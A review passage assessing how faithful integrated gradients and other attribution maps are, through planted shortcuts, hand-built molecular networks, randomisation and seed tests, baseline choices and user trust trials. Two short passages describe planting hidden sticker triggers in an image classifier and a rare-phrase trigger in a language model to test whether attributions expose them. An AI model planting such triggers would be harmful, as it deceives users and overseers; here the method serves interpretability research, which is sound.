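A more lenient target gave a different ranking. It weights the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal, so the target depends partly on the method being tested. Integrated gradients scored 0.85 on it and the squared SmoothGrad 0.89. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports a similar experiment with a planted background, where integrated gradients with smoothing and squaring did better than the plain method. Whether squaring helps seems to depend on the target.

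Even the stricter target is valid only if the network ignores the animal. The test on empty backgrounds shows that the background alone is enough for a prediction, but the animal may still contribute when it is there.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted smaller features. They retrained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on pictures of which a tiny fraction carried a sticker and a false label. For example, the model learned to label any picture with a smiley sticker "bullfrog", and a wallet with a green star "orangutan". The four stickers, each covering about 8% of the image, produced the false label on 92% to 98% of new pictures.

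They ran 16 methods from the Captum library on 100 pictures with stickers and measured how well each map correlated with the sticker's location. They did the same with a second classifier, VGG19. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which traces outlines in the picture without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five more methods did modestly better on average: the plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling (which estimates the same kind of value as SHAP). Integrated gradients was not among them. Except for the plain gradient, all the methods that beat the edge detector alter the picture and run the network again.

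The measure is harsh because a map that lit up only the smiley's eyes would correlate poorly with the whole sticker, even though an engineer could see from it what was wrong. Occlusion also has an advantage because its maps are blocky and the stickers are square. A low correlation can mean that the map missed the sticker or that it highlighted pixels elsewhere, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool.

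### Noticing the shortcut and acting on it

A map that highlights a shortcut helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. These are the median ratings:

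| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When shown integrated gradients maps, participants gave the network that relied on backgrounds the same median rating as the sound one. Most said that its maps failed to highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They firmly rejected the network trained with wrong labels, mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. With so few participants, a one-point difference between methods means little. The results show more clearly that people judged the networks mainly by their predictions.

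In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues swapped 10% of the labels in the birds-and-dogs data. For a given picture, a network trained with the wrong label and one trained with the right label produced very similar maps, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 across all methods, so the maps could hardly have exposed the wrong labels.

The participants also had no hint of what the flaw might be, which matters a great deal according to a follow-up led by Adebayo, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Explanation methods have often confirmed shortcuts that researchers already suspected, but they seem less reliable at revealing ones that nobody expected.

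Casper and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 people, but about tools that generate new images to reveal what triggers a network's errors. People using any single tool picked the right trigger from eight options no more than half the time.

### Gradients on the wrong half of the picture

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, looked for false highlights. They stacked two blocks in random order in each picture. One was a handwritten digit that determined the label, and the other was a square with two diagonals that was the same for every label. In ordinary networks the plain gradient highlighted both blocks, but in networks trained to resist small deliberate distortions of the input, it highlighted only the digit.

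They call this effect feature leakage. The gradient marks places where the informative feature appears in other pictures, even if the feature is absent from those places in this one. They also prove that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the task.

The square contains no information about the label, so a reader who takes the highlight as evidence about the label is mistaken. But a network that has to find digits in either half must respond to changes in both, and drawing a digit over the square could well change its output. The gradient may therefore accurately show how the network would react to small changes.

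Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of ordinary photographs by gradient size, then trained new networks on pictures that kept only the top-ranked or only the bottom-ranked pixels. If the ranking is informative, networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate. This held for a simple network that reads house numbers, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks can grossly violate this expectation.

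All of these results are for plain gradients. With a black baseline, integrated gradients would remove the highlights on black pixels around the square, but could still highlight the square's white lines.

### Molecular networks built by hand

A trained network may rely on something its trainers did not intend. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoided this uncertainty by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule.

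They are graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element and how many hydrogen atoms it carries. In every layer, atoms receive messages from their neighbours. The message from one atom to another is a product of three factors:

message = (sender matches) × (receiver matches) × (bond matches)

For a real molecule, each factor in the first layer is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up the messages each atom receives, subtracts a threshold and applies ReLU. To detect a nitrogen atom with at least four carbon neighbours, for instance, it computes ReLU(n − 3), where n is the number of carbon neighbours. Later layers combine these results to detect larger structures, and the last step outputs 1 if the evidence at some atom covers the whole motif, and 0 otherwise.

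Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on molecules that contain its motif and on more than five million that don't, including many that closely resemble it. They found no errors, so the correct attribution is known, and it should rank the atoms in the motif above all the others. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen motif atom outranks a randomly chosen other atom in the same molecule, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

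The baseline is also unusually clean. Setting an atom's numbers to zero has the same effect as deleting the atom, and with all of them at zero the output is 0. Under these conditions integrated gradients did very well:

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 |
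| Gradient times input | 0.500 |

SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were designed for graph networks. The two simple gradient methods fail because the output is flat at the actual molecule, the problem that integrated gradients was invented to solve. For 11 of the 14 motifs, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested.

A different final step, which takes the maximum over all atoms, lowered its mean score to 0.971. If a molecule contains two copies of the motif, the maximum passes the gradient to only one of them, and the other receives no attribution. Matuszek and colleagues count this as an error. However, deleting either copy would leave the network's prediction unchanged, so a test that changes one atom at a time would not show that the network relies on either.

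### A false highlight, step by step

Integrated gradients did worst on a motif that begins with a nitrogen atom bonded to two ethyl groups (two-carbon chains) and a longer chain. It misranked atoms in 173 of 1,137 molecules (15%).

In one of these molecules, the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour, a methyl group that is not part of the motif. The network detects the motif with or without the methyl group. It has one detector for nitrogen atoms with three carbon neighbours and another for those with four, and either can lead to an output of 1. Yet the methyl carbon gets a larger attribution than two of the atoms in the motif.

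The cause lies in the blends between the baseline and the molecule. At fraction α of the way, every number that was 1 is α, and so each of the three factors in a message is α. Each message is α³, the four carbons together send 4α³, and the detector for four neighbours computes ReLU(4α³ − 3):

| Fraction of the way (α) | Sum of messages | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 0 |
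| 0.95 | 3.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.98 | 3.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |

The error then arises as follows:

1. Until α reaches about 0.91, the sum is below 3. The detector outputs 0, and a slightly stronger methyl carbon would make no difference to it.
2. Beyond that point the sum exceeds the threshold. A slight increase in the methyl carbon's number now raises the detector's output, exactly as much as the same increase in any of the other three carbons.
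3. The increase passes through the later layers, from the nitrogen to the next atom in the chain, then to the one after that, and finally to the network's output.
4. The methyl carbon's slope therefore jumps from about α = 0.96 and peaks at around 0.98.
5. Integrated gradients averages the slopes over the whole line, so this short burst gives the methyl carbon a positive attribution.

The attribution correctly describes what the network does with the blends, but no molecule contains 97% of an atom. A chemist wants to know about molecules, and on those the methyl carbon makes no difference to the output. If the baseline were the same molecule without the methyl carbon, the output would be 1 for both, so by completeness the carbon's attributions would sum to 0.

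In this network, a partly present methyl carbon does affect the output, because it disturbs the detector for three neighbours before the other detector can take over. A network for another motif shows that an atom can be falsely highlighted without such an effect. In one molecule, a ring carbon gets more attribution than part of the motif, although fading it in or out never changes the output while the other atoms are at full strength. It gets this attribution only because any extra signal raises the output when all the atoms are dimmed almost to the threshold.

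### Two networks with the same predictions

Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to build a network that makes integrated gradients fail. The motif is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. The original network detects it in one layer, and integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules tested. The new network has six layers, four of which only pass signals on. They do this by multiplying each signal by a message from neighbouring atoms that carries little information beyond the presence of an atom.

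On real molecules, the extra factors never change which atoms carry the signal, so the two networks make the same predictions. On the blends, the factors are below 1, and the output also has nonzero slopes for neighbouring atoms outside the motif. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules, although its mean score was 0.97.

Two networks can make the same predictions for every molecule and still produce different attribution maps. The axiom of implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because the two networks' outputs differ on blends that correspond to no molecule.

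### Atoms that the map misses

Attribution errors appeared when Matuszek and colleagues hand-built one more network from a widely used type of layer. The network detects molecules that contain both a fluorine atom bonded to something and an oxygen atom double-bonded to carbon, with an output above 0.5 counting as a detection. The network classified about a million molecules without error. Integrated gradients had a mean score of 0.71 and ranked the atoms perfectly in none of 9,999 molecules. The plain gradient had a mean score of 0.79 and ranked them perfectly in three.

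In the maps they inspected, integrated gradients consistently gave the oxygen no attribution. This is because the network represents oxygen by a row of zeros, the same as the baseline, just as a black cat gets no attribution against a black baseline. Yet the network depends on the oxygen, because swapping it for sulphur would switch off that part of the detector.

The atom next to the fluorine was also not highlighted. The network needs an atom there to receive the fluorine's message, but it can be any element. Integrated gradients was applied only to the atoms' features, so it could not assign attribution to an atom's presence.

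Across these studies, integrated gradients both misses features the model uses and highlights features it ignores. The evidence of misses comes from trained text networks as well as from this hand-built one. The clearest evidence of false highlights comes from hand-built networks, because only there can researchers be sure that the model ignores an atom.

### Large language models

None of these experiments uses the kind of large language model behind today's chatbots. The text networks choose between two labels, and Bastings and colleagues warn that results may differ for models of another size or depth. Applying integrated gradients to a chatbot also requires several choices that don't arise with a classifier.

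The features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They include the instructions, the user's question and any part of the answer the model has already produced.

The output is harder to define, because integrated gradients needs a single number and a language model produces many. For each token it generates, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The user could choose one token's logit, its probability or the difference between two logits. Suppose a model answers "No" to a question, and the word "Answer:" at the end of the prompt contributes 2 units to the logit of "No" and 2 units to the logit of "Yes". If the output is the logit of "No", that word gets an attribution of 2. If the output is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", the word gets 0, by linearity. The single logit is suited to studying why the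 model said "No" at all, and the difference to studying why it preferred "No" to "Yes".

To attribute a whole sentence, the user can add up the log probabilities of its tokens. Earlier words of the answer then count as features for later ones, and can receive much of the attribution even if the model produced them only because of something in the prompt.

Such choices already mattered in BERT. With the mask-token baseline, switching from logits to probabilities lowered the average precision on single-word shortcuts from 0.80 to about 0.52. Models that write text from left to right usually have no mask token, so their users may have to use zeros or padding as the baseline, which did worse in BERT.

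The planted-shortcut design could also work for language models. A researcher could train a model to give a fixed reply whenever a rare phrase appears, confirm that removing the phrase stops the reply, and check whether integrated gradients ranks the phrase first. The result would hold only for the chosen output and baseline, so a different choice of either would need its own test.

### From planted features to ordinary ones

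Planted features may be much easier to find than the real flaws a model picks up in ordinary training. The invented words always predicted the label, and Casper and colleagues note that networks learn stickers especially strongly. An ordinary model may instead rely a little on each of hundreds of correlated features. Finding a planted feature is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a subtle one, but if the method misses an invented word that alone decides the label, this is a serious warning about that combination of model and baseline.

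Hand-built networks could err in the other direction, because their detectors switch on abruptly near the end of the path and trained networks may be smoother. Trained networks may also mix more information from neighbouring atoms, which Matuszek and colleagues suspect would make false highlights worse. They make no claim about how common the failures are in trained networks, and they warn against using their benchmark to rank methods. The 15% error rate applies to one motif and one way of detecting it, so it can't be used as an estimate for a hospital's or a lender's model.

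## What makes an attribution map change

An attribution map describes how one model handles one input. It should change when the model changes, and stay much the same when only incidental choices change, such as how a picture is stored or the random seed used in training. Researchers can test both properties on ordinary trained networks without knowing what the networks rely on.

### Replacing the learned weights

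Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the randomisation check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a photograph classifier, with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. At each stage they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. The network gradually loses what it learned, so a map that barely changes cannot depend much on the training.

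One of their measures was rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. For integrated gradients, the correlation stayed high when they used absolute values, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several layers. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

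The picture's outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its difference from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black, 80% of the picture is black, and two networks give the remaining pixels unrelated attributions, with either sign equally likely. Black pixels always get 0, so ranking by absolute value puts them last in both maps and gives a rank correlation of 0.98, while ranking by signed value gives a correlation of 0.

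Sundararajan and Taly raised this objection in a short note responding to an early version of the work. They traced the apparent failure to ignoring the signs of the attributions and counting pixels that get zero attribution because of the baseline. Once they corrected both, the attributions of the random and trained networks were uncorrelated. They added that researchers still needed to find out how viewers interpret the difference.

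The argument in the note supports the attribution values better than it supports the pictures made from them. The code in TensorFlow's tutorial adds the absolute values of the attributions, so it draws the kind of map that did badly in the check. A recognizable bird in such a map is little evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

Other critics dispute what the check can show about any method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task confounds the check, so some of the original conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks. For instance, if the object is the only thing in the picture, maps of very different networks may all have to highlight it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Signals that were strong there will probably still contribute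 strongly to the output, so even a faithful map should change only partly. They also show that uninformative random maps easily get high scores. The check can therefore expose a map that ignores the learned weights, but passing it is only weak evidence that a map is faithful.

Smoothing can also hide a change of model. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen compared ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist small image distortions. The two networks' plain gradient maps had an average structural similarity of 0.239. When the researchers used guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals, to draw the ordinary network's map, its similarity to the other network's plain gradient map rose to 0.377. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. The researchers reached the same conclusion for integrated gradients by comparing it with gradient times input, which integrated gradients smooths.

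### Retraining from another random start

Training the same network twice gives two different models, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of each network and compared their maps. The copies of ResNet18, a small image classifier, had similar accuracy, between 87.4% and 89.1% on ten classes of photographs.

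For each pixel, they calculated the average attribution over the copies, μ, and the standard deviation, σ. The signal-to-noise ratio of a picture is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. Above 1, what the copies have in common outweighs what varies between them.

Integrated gradients scored between 0.58 and 0.74 across three network designs and two image datasets. A score of 0.7 means the variation is about 1.4 times as large as the common part. Plain gradients scored 0.44 to 0.59 and SHAP 0.25 to 0.42. Only GradCAM, which marks coarse regions using a network's later layers, ever scored above 1.

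How much this matters depends on the conclusion a reader wants to draw. A biologist who treats one network's map as evidence about a disease may be looking largely at the effects of chance in training. An auditor wants to know about the one network a company uses, and that network's map may be correct even if another copy's map looks different. Woerl and colleagues stress that the variation does not make the maps wrong. After viewing many maps in succession, they suspect that it comes partly from the copies focusing on different features of the same object and partly from background noise. The ratio cannot separate these two sources.

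Averaging the maps of n copies improves the ratio by a factor of √n. With 30 copies, that factor is about 5.5, which would raise a ratio of 0.7 to 3.8. But the averaged map shows what the copies share and may not fit any one of them. It also keeps any bias that comes from the network's design, because all the copies share that bias. Fixing the starting weights helps less. For plain gradients, it raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, because the order of the examples still varied.

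### Changing how the input is stored

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) shifted every input by a constant and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate. The adjusted network makes the same predictions on the shifted inputs as the original network makes on the original inputs, so their attribution maps ought to match.

Changing the input format can change an attribution even when the output stays the same. Suppose a network takes one pixel as input, with black as 0 and white as 1, and outputs 3x. In a second format, black is −1 and white is 0, and the network computes 3x + 3. A white pixel gives an output of 3 in both formats. With a baseline of zero, it gets an attribution of 3 in the first format but 0 in the second, because zero means white there.

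If the baseline is black in both formats, the attribution is 3 each time. This holds for any network, because shifting the input and the baseline together changes neither the distance between them nor the slopes along the way. Kindermans and colleagues found that integrated gradients passed their test with a black baseline and failed with a vector of zeros. It is easy to mistake zero for black, but many image programs subtract the average colour before a picture reaches the network, and zero then means that average colour. Captum's default baseline is zero, so it can be black in one project and grey in another.

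Small random changes to the picture also affect the map. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divided the relative change in the map by the relative change in the picture and took the largest ratio from 50 random changes. For integrated gradients, this ratio was between 19 and 134 on six classifiers, so the map changed far more than the picture did. Someone who wants to mislead can also alter the map while leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

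### Settings and baselines

Many methods have settings that users choose by habit. Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's map of the same prediction can change with the random seed. When they tested occlusion with a sliding square patch, changing the patch's width by one pixel hardly altered the map, but the map's accuracy at locating objects varied by about 10% of the average. They note that most papers report averages over a whole dataset, which hide this variation in individual maps.

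Integrated gradients has no random seed, and users can tell from the completeness error when they have taken too few steps. The choice of baseline has a much larger effect, because the attributions divide up the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

Kim, Lee and colleagues measured this effect with a score called DiffID in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). A program reveals the pixels of a picture in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the network's confidence in its prediction. The area under that curve is the insertion score. The deletion score is the area under the curve when the program removes pixels in the same order. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so it is high when revealing the top-ranked pixels raises confidence early and removing them lowers it early.

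On 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18, integrated gradients had a DiffID of 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Changing only the baseline almost doubled the score. The blurred copy isn't necessarily the correct baseline, because the test also has to replace the removed pixels with something, and a baseline that resembles the replacement may have an advantage.

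An attribution map also depends on whether it is computed from the network's logit or its probability. Kim and colleagues' own variant scored lower with the logit in all nine combinations of network and dataset, by 0.129 on average. Woerl and colleagues had chosen logits for plain gradients because the slope of a probability vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1. This is less of a problem for methods that combine slopes along a whole path.

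### Noise from flat stretches of the path

As a picture brightens from black, the network's output typically changes little at first, then rises quickly and levels off. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the parts of this brightening where the output hardly changes contribute disproportionately to the attributions.

Completeness permits this because it constrains only the sum of the contributions. Over a stretch where the output stays level, the pixels' contributions must sum to zero, but individual contributions can still be large. In deep networks, the slopes can also jump erratically from one blend to the next, which scatters bright specks over the map. Miglani and colleagues proposed a variant that mainly counts the stretches where the output is still changing, and reported that it was more faithful and less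 sensitive to noise.

However, the slopes where the output is flat are not necessarily noise. One example is F(a, b) = a − ReLU(b − 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2). The output rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the path. It stays at 1 on the second half because a raises it as fast as b lowers it. Integrated gradients gives +2 to a and −1 to b, and two thirds of the total attribution, ignoring signs, comes from the flat half. Both attributions are still right, because setting a to 0 lowers the output by 2 and setting b to 0 raises it by 1.

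### Whether the variants cure it

Several variants try to suppress the noise by changing the path or the weighting:

- Guided IG alters only the pixels with the smallest slopes at each step, and so steers around steep regions.
- Spectral IG, the variant by Kim and colleagues, splits the difference between picture and baseline into components and introduces broad structure before fine detail.
- IDGI keeps the straight path, but divides each step's change in output among the features in proportion to their squared slopes.
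- ERIG, the variant by Myana and colleagues, also divides each step's change, but evens out the shares.

With gᵢ for the slope of feature i, its share in ERIG is

exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ² / τ),

where the sum runs over all features and τ, usually 3, controls how even the shares are.

In the example above, IDGI assigns nothing on the flat half, because there is no change in output to divide. It gives 1 to a and 0 to b, so a reader would conclude that b is irrelevant. ERIG gives 0.58 to a and 0.42 to b, although b lowers the output. Because exp(0) is 1, ERIG's formula gives even a feature that the network ignores a positive share of every increase, which violates the dummy axiom. Both variants satisfy completeness, so a zero completeness error would not reveal these problems.

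Tests on real networks give a mixed picture. Myana and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet photographs with several measures. Overlap is the area shared by the bright region and the object, divided by the area that the two cover together. Their noise score estimates the variance of random-looking fluctuations in the map and rises by 1 each time that variance falls to a tenth. These are the results for ResNet101, a larger image classifier:

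| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with object | Noise score (higher is cleaner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 6.6 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 | 8.0 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 9.4 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 16.8 |

Whether Guided IG improves on integrated gradients depends on how it is tested. On all six networks, it produced cleaner maps than integrated gradients but had worse deletion scores. Kim and colleagues, who used different networks and a different deletion procedure, found that Guided IG had better deletion scores on ImageNet. It had a higher DiffID than integrated gradients in six of their nine combinations of network and dataset.

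ERIG's maps score as cleaner partly because their attributions are smaller. The noise score does not adjust for the size of the attributions, so dividing every number in a map by 1,000 would raise the score by 6 without changing the picture. ERIG's numbers are tiny because it spreads each step's change over all the pixels. Scale also partly explains its stability. On ResNet101, the largest change in the map under random noise was about 8,000 times smaller for ERIG than for integrated gradients, but only about 28 times smaller after adjusting for scale. Stability also doesn't make a map informative, since a map that gave every pixel the same value would be very stable and contain no information. Myana and colleagues themselves warn that less noise does not guarantee faithfulness.

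They also ran a test that comes closer to measuring what a network relies on, using artificial pictures of birds whose parts a program can delete one at a time. For ResNet-50, the rank correlation between a part's attribution and the drop in output when that part was deleted was 0.18 for integrated gradients, 0.22 for ERIG, 0.23 for IDGI and −0.13 for Guided IG. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, it was 0.53 for ERIG and 0.30 for integrated gradients. (These correlations are converted from the published scores, which run from 0 to 1.) The better variants can help, but even they ranked the parts poorly on ResNet-50.

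Much of Spectral IG's advantage also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, its DiffID was 0.345, against 0.156 for integrated gradients. With a blurred baseline, the scores were 0.314 and 0.304. With a mean-colour baseline, Guided IG scored slightly higher than Spectral IG. On text, where the order of the components has no obvious meaning, Spectral IG at its default setting did worse than integrated gradients in three of four tests. Kim and colleagues say the argument for their path does not establish that the attributions are faithful.

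ERIG is less sensitive to the colour of the baseline. Myana and colleagues tested it with twelve baselines on two networks, but did not run the same comparison for plain integrated gradients. Black, white, random and average colours gave similar insertion, deletion and overlap scores. This is plausible because ERIG never multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline can still receive attribution. Random noise baselines gave less predictable results. One kind reduced the overlap with objects from 0.132 to 0.032 on one network but barely changed it on the other. Even when average scores are similar, the maps for a single photograph may differ.

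All these comparisons come from papers that introduce a new variant, and each variant ranked at or near the top in its own paper. The comparisons are better evidence for trying a variant on a particular network than for replacing integrated gradients everywhere.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared popular attribution methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They measured agreement partly by the share of the most important features that two methods have in common. They found that the methods often disagree, and that practitioners often resolve the disagreements with ad hoc rules.

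Disagreement need not mean that anyone has made a mistake. The lender's score F(a, b) = a × ReLU(1 − b), for the applicant with income 1 and debt 2, gives four different answers when zero is the reference value:

| Calculation | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the applicant's values | 0 | 0 |
| Current output minus output with the feature at 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | +¼ | −¼ |
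| SHAP | +½ | −½ |

Every number is correct. The slopes show that a small change in income or debt would leave the score at 0. Setting debt to 0 would raise the score to 1, while setting income to 0 would change nothing. Integrated gradients divides the total change in score between the two features as they grow together, and SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. An applicant who asks whether paying off all debt would help needs the second row.

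Disagreement between methods does indicate an error when they should give the same result. In an additive model, integrated gradients, SHAP and setting one feature at a time to its baseline value must all give identical numbers if they use the same baseline and output. If the numbers differ, someone has probably used too few steps, too few samples or mismatched settings. Two runs of the same method that differ only in random seed should also agree closely.

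Agreement can mislead too, when methods share a weakness, as integrated gradients and gradient times input do on BERT with a zero baseline.

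## Experiments on how people read and trust attribution maps

Researchers have tested whether people accept a prediction because the attribution map beside it looks sensible by showing people maps and recording what they do with the predictions. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial of this kind with integrated gradients.

### A trial with real, misleading and random maps

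Chu and colleagues recruited 1,058 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants guessed the ages of people in photographs, and the best guessers earned a bonus. People and networks can both guess ages, but not very well, and they often disagree. A person can therefore gain by following the network's prediction in some cases and rejecting it in others. The network had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half of the photographs and less accurate on the other half.

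The researchers assigned participants to conditions at random. Some guessed without help, and some saw the network's prediction. Three more groups saw the prediction together with a map:

- Real map: integrated gradients for the network that made the prediction. These maps mostly highlighted the area around the eyes, then lines on the face, then the mouth and nose.
- Shortcut map: integrated gradients for a second network, whose training photographs had brighter backgrounds the older the person was. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
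- Random map: coloured blobs near the edge of the photograph, which had nothing to do with any network.

The same good network made every prediction, so these three groups differed only in the maps they saw. All three received a short guide to reading the maps and were told to consider them.

| Condition | Average error in years (95% interval) | Rating of the maps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | |
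| Prediction alone | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | 5.37 |
| Prediction and shortcut map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | 4.71 |

The predictions clearly helped. None of the maps made a statistically significant difference beyond that.

Participants used one rating to judge both how easy a map was to understand and whether it seemed reasonable, so they could give a high mark to a map that was clear but unreasonable. Even so, random blobs scored surprisingly high, above the midpoint of the scale.

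Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a participant's guess and the network's prediction. If the network predicts 40, a participant who guesses 41 counts as trusting it more than one who guesses 50. They adjusted for differences between participants and between photographs, then compared each group with the people who saw the prediction alone. Guesses were 0.4 years closer to the prediction in the group that saw real maps, and 0.5 years further from it in both the shortcut-map and random-map groups. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance.

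This measures agreement but not the reasons for it, though the participants' comments help a little. Some people with random maps noticed that the colours were in the wrong places and gave the prediction less weight. Others noticed this too but accepted the prediction because the ages sounded about right. One person described the shortcut maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". The testers in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog pictures also judged networks mainly by their predictions.

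It was often sensible to go along with the prediction. The network was good, so participants who rejected its predictions because of a random map would probably have guessed worse. The trial therefore doesn't prove that they were wrong to disregard the bad maps. It does suggest that seeing the wall highlighted does little to make people doubt a prediction, which would matter if a real network relied on the wall.

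### What the lack of significant differences means

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. For random maps, the 95% interval on the trust measure runs from guesses 0.3 years closer to the prediction to 1.5 years further away, so the trial is compatible with both no effect and a moderate loss of trust. Chu and colleagues point out that effects at the ends of their intervals would be sizeable.

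They had planned for this problem, calculating that about 828 guesses in each condition would give them a 93% chance of detecting a true difference of one year between two conditions. But this calculation treats every guess as independent. Each participant made about ten guesses, and someone who guesses too low once will tend to do so again, so the real chance was probably lower.

The order of the errors (8.0, 8.5 and 8.7 years) is only weak evidence that better maps led to better guesses. Two other groups saw the shortcut or random maps without the usual statement of the network's accuracy. Their average errors were 8.2 and 8.0 years respectively, so the group with random maps did as well as the group with real maps had done in the main comparison.

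The trial is more informative about large effects. After the same kind of adjustment, people with random maps guessed 1.6 years more accurately than people with no help (interval 0.9 to 2.5 years), compared with an improvement of 1.8 years from the prediction alone. If the random maps had destroyed trust in the predictions, most of the benefit from the predictions would have disappeared.

The real maps also didn't protect people from the network's bad predictions. When the human guess was better than average and the network's was worse, seeing the prediction added 1.1 years to the error, with or without the real map.

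One likely reason is that the maps contain little that helps anyone guess an age. Participants who saw real maps without the prediction had an average error of 9.7 years, against 10.0 for those with no help, and this difference was not significant either. In the survey, people reported looking at highlighted details such as wrinkles, but they couldn't use them to guess better. They also spent little time on the maps, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph with the prediction and a real map, compared with 5.2 seconds with the prediction alone.

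Changes unrelated to attributions worked equally well. Chu and colleagues introduced the network to one group as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot. They showed another group each prediction as a range of ages, with wider ranges for less certain predictions. Both groups had an average error of 8.0 years.

Chu and colleagues accept that people with thorough training in reading maps might do better than people with a short guide. But they note that earlier studies of such training, on a different task, found no improvement once people could also see the predictions.

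### How the drawing changes what people see

The participants saw drawings made from the attributions, not the attributions themselves. For each photograph, a program added up the absolute values of each pixel's attributions and divided these sums by their 98th percentile. About 2% of the pixels therefore reach full strength in every map, however small the attributions are.

A small example shows how much information such steps can remove. Suppose a network gives the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat, the probability at the baseline is 0, and the attributions for three regions are as follows:

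| Photograph | Water jets | Hull | Sky | Probability of "fireboat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | +0.006 | +0.003 | −0.001 | 0.008 |
| C | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

A program that takes absolute values and divides by the largest one in each photograph draws the same map for A, B and C, with the jets at full brightness, the hull at 50% and the sky at 17%. Yet the network gives "fireboat" a fairly high probability in A and a probability near zero in B, and in C the hull lowers the probability. If the program used one scale for all the photographs, B would be nearly black. If it used a different colour for negative attributions, the hull in C would look different from the hull in A.

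Absolute values can also exaggerate outlines. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) observes that positive and negative attributions often lie on opposite sides of the same edge. If the two sides get +0.30 and −0.29, together they add only 0.01 to the output, but both look about as bright as the hull in photograph A. The paper recommends that experts first see both signs in different colours. The program can then leave out the negative attributions if they are mostly redundant.

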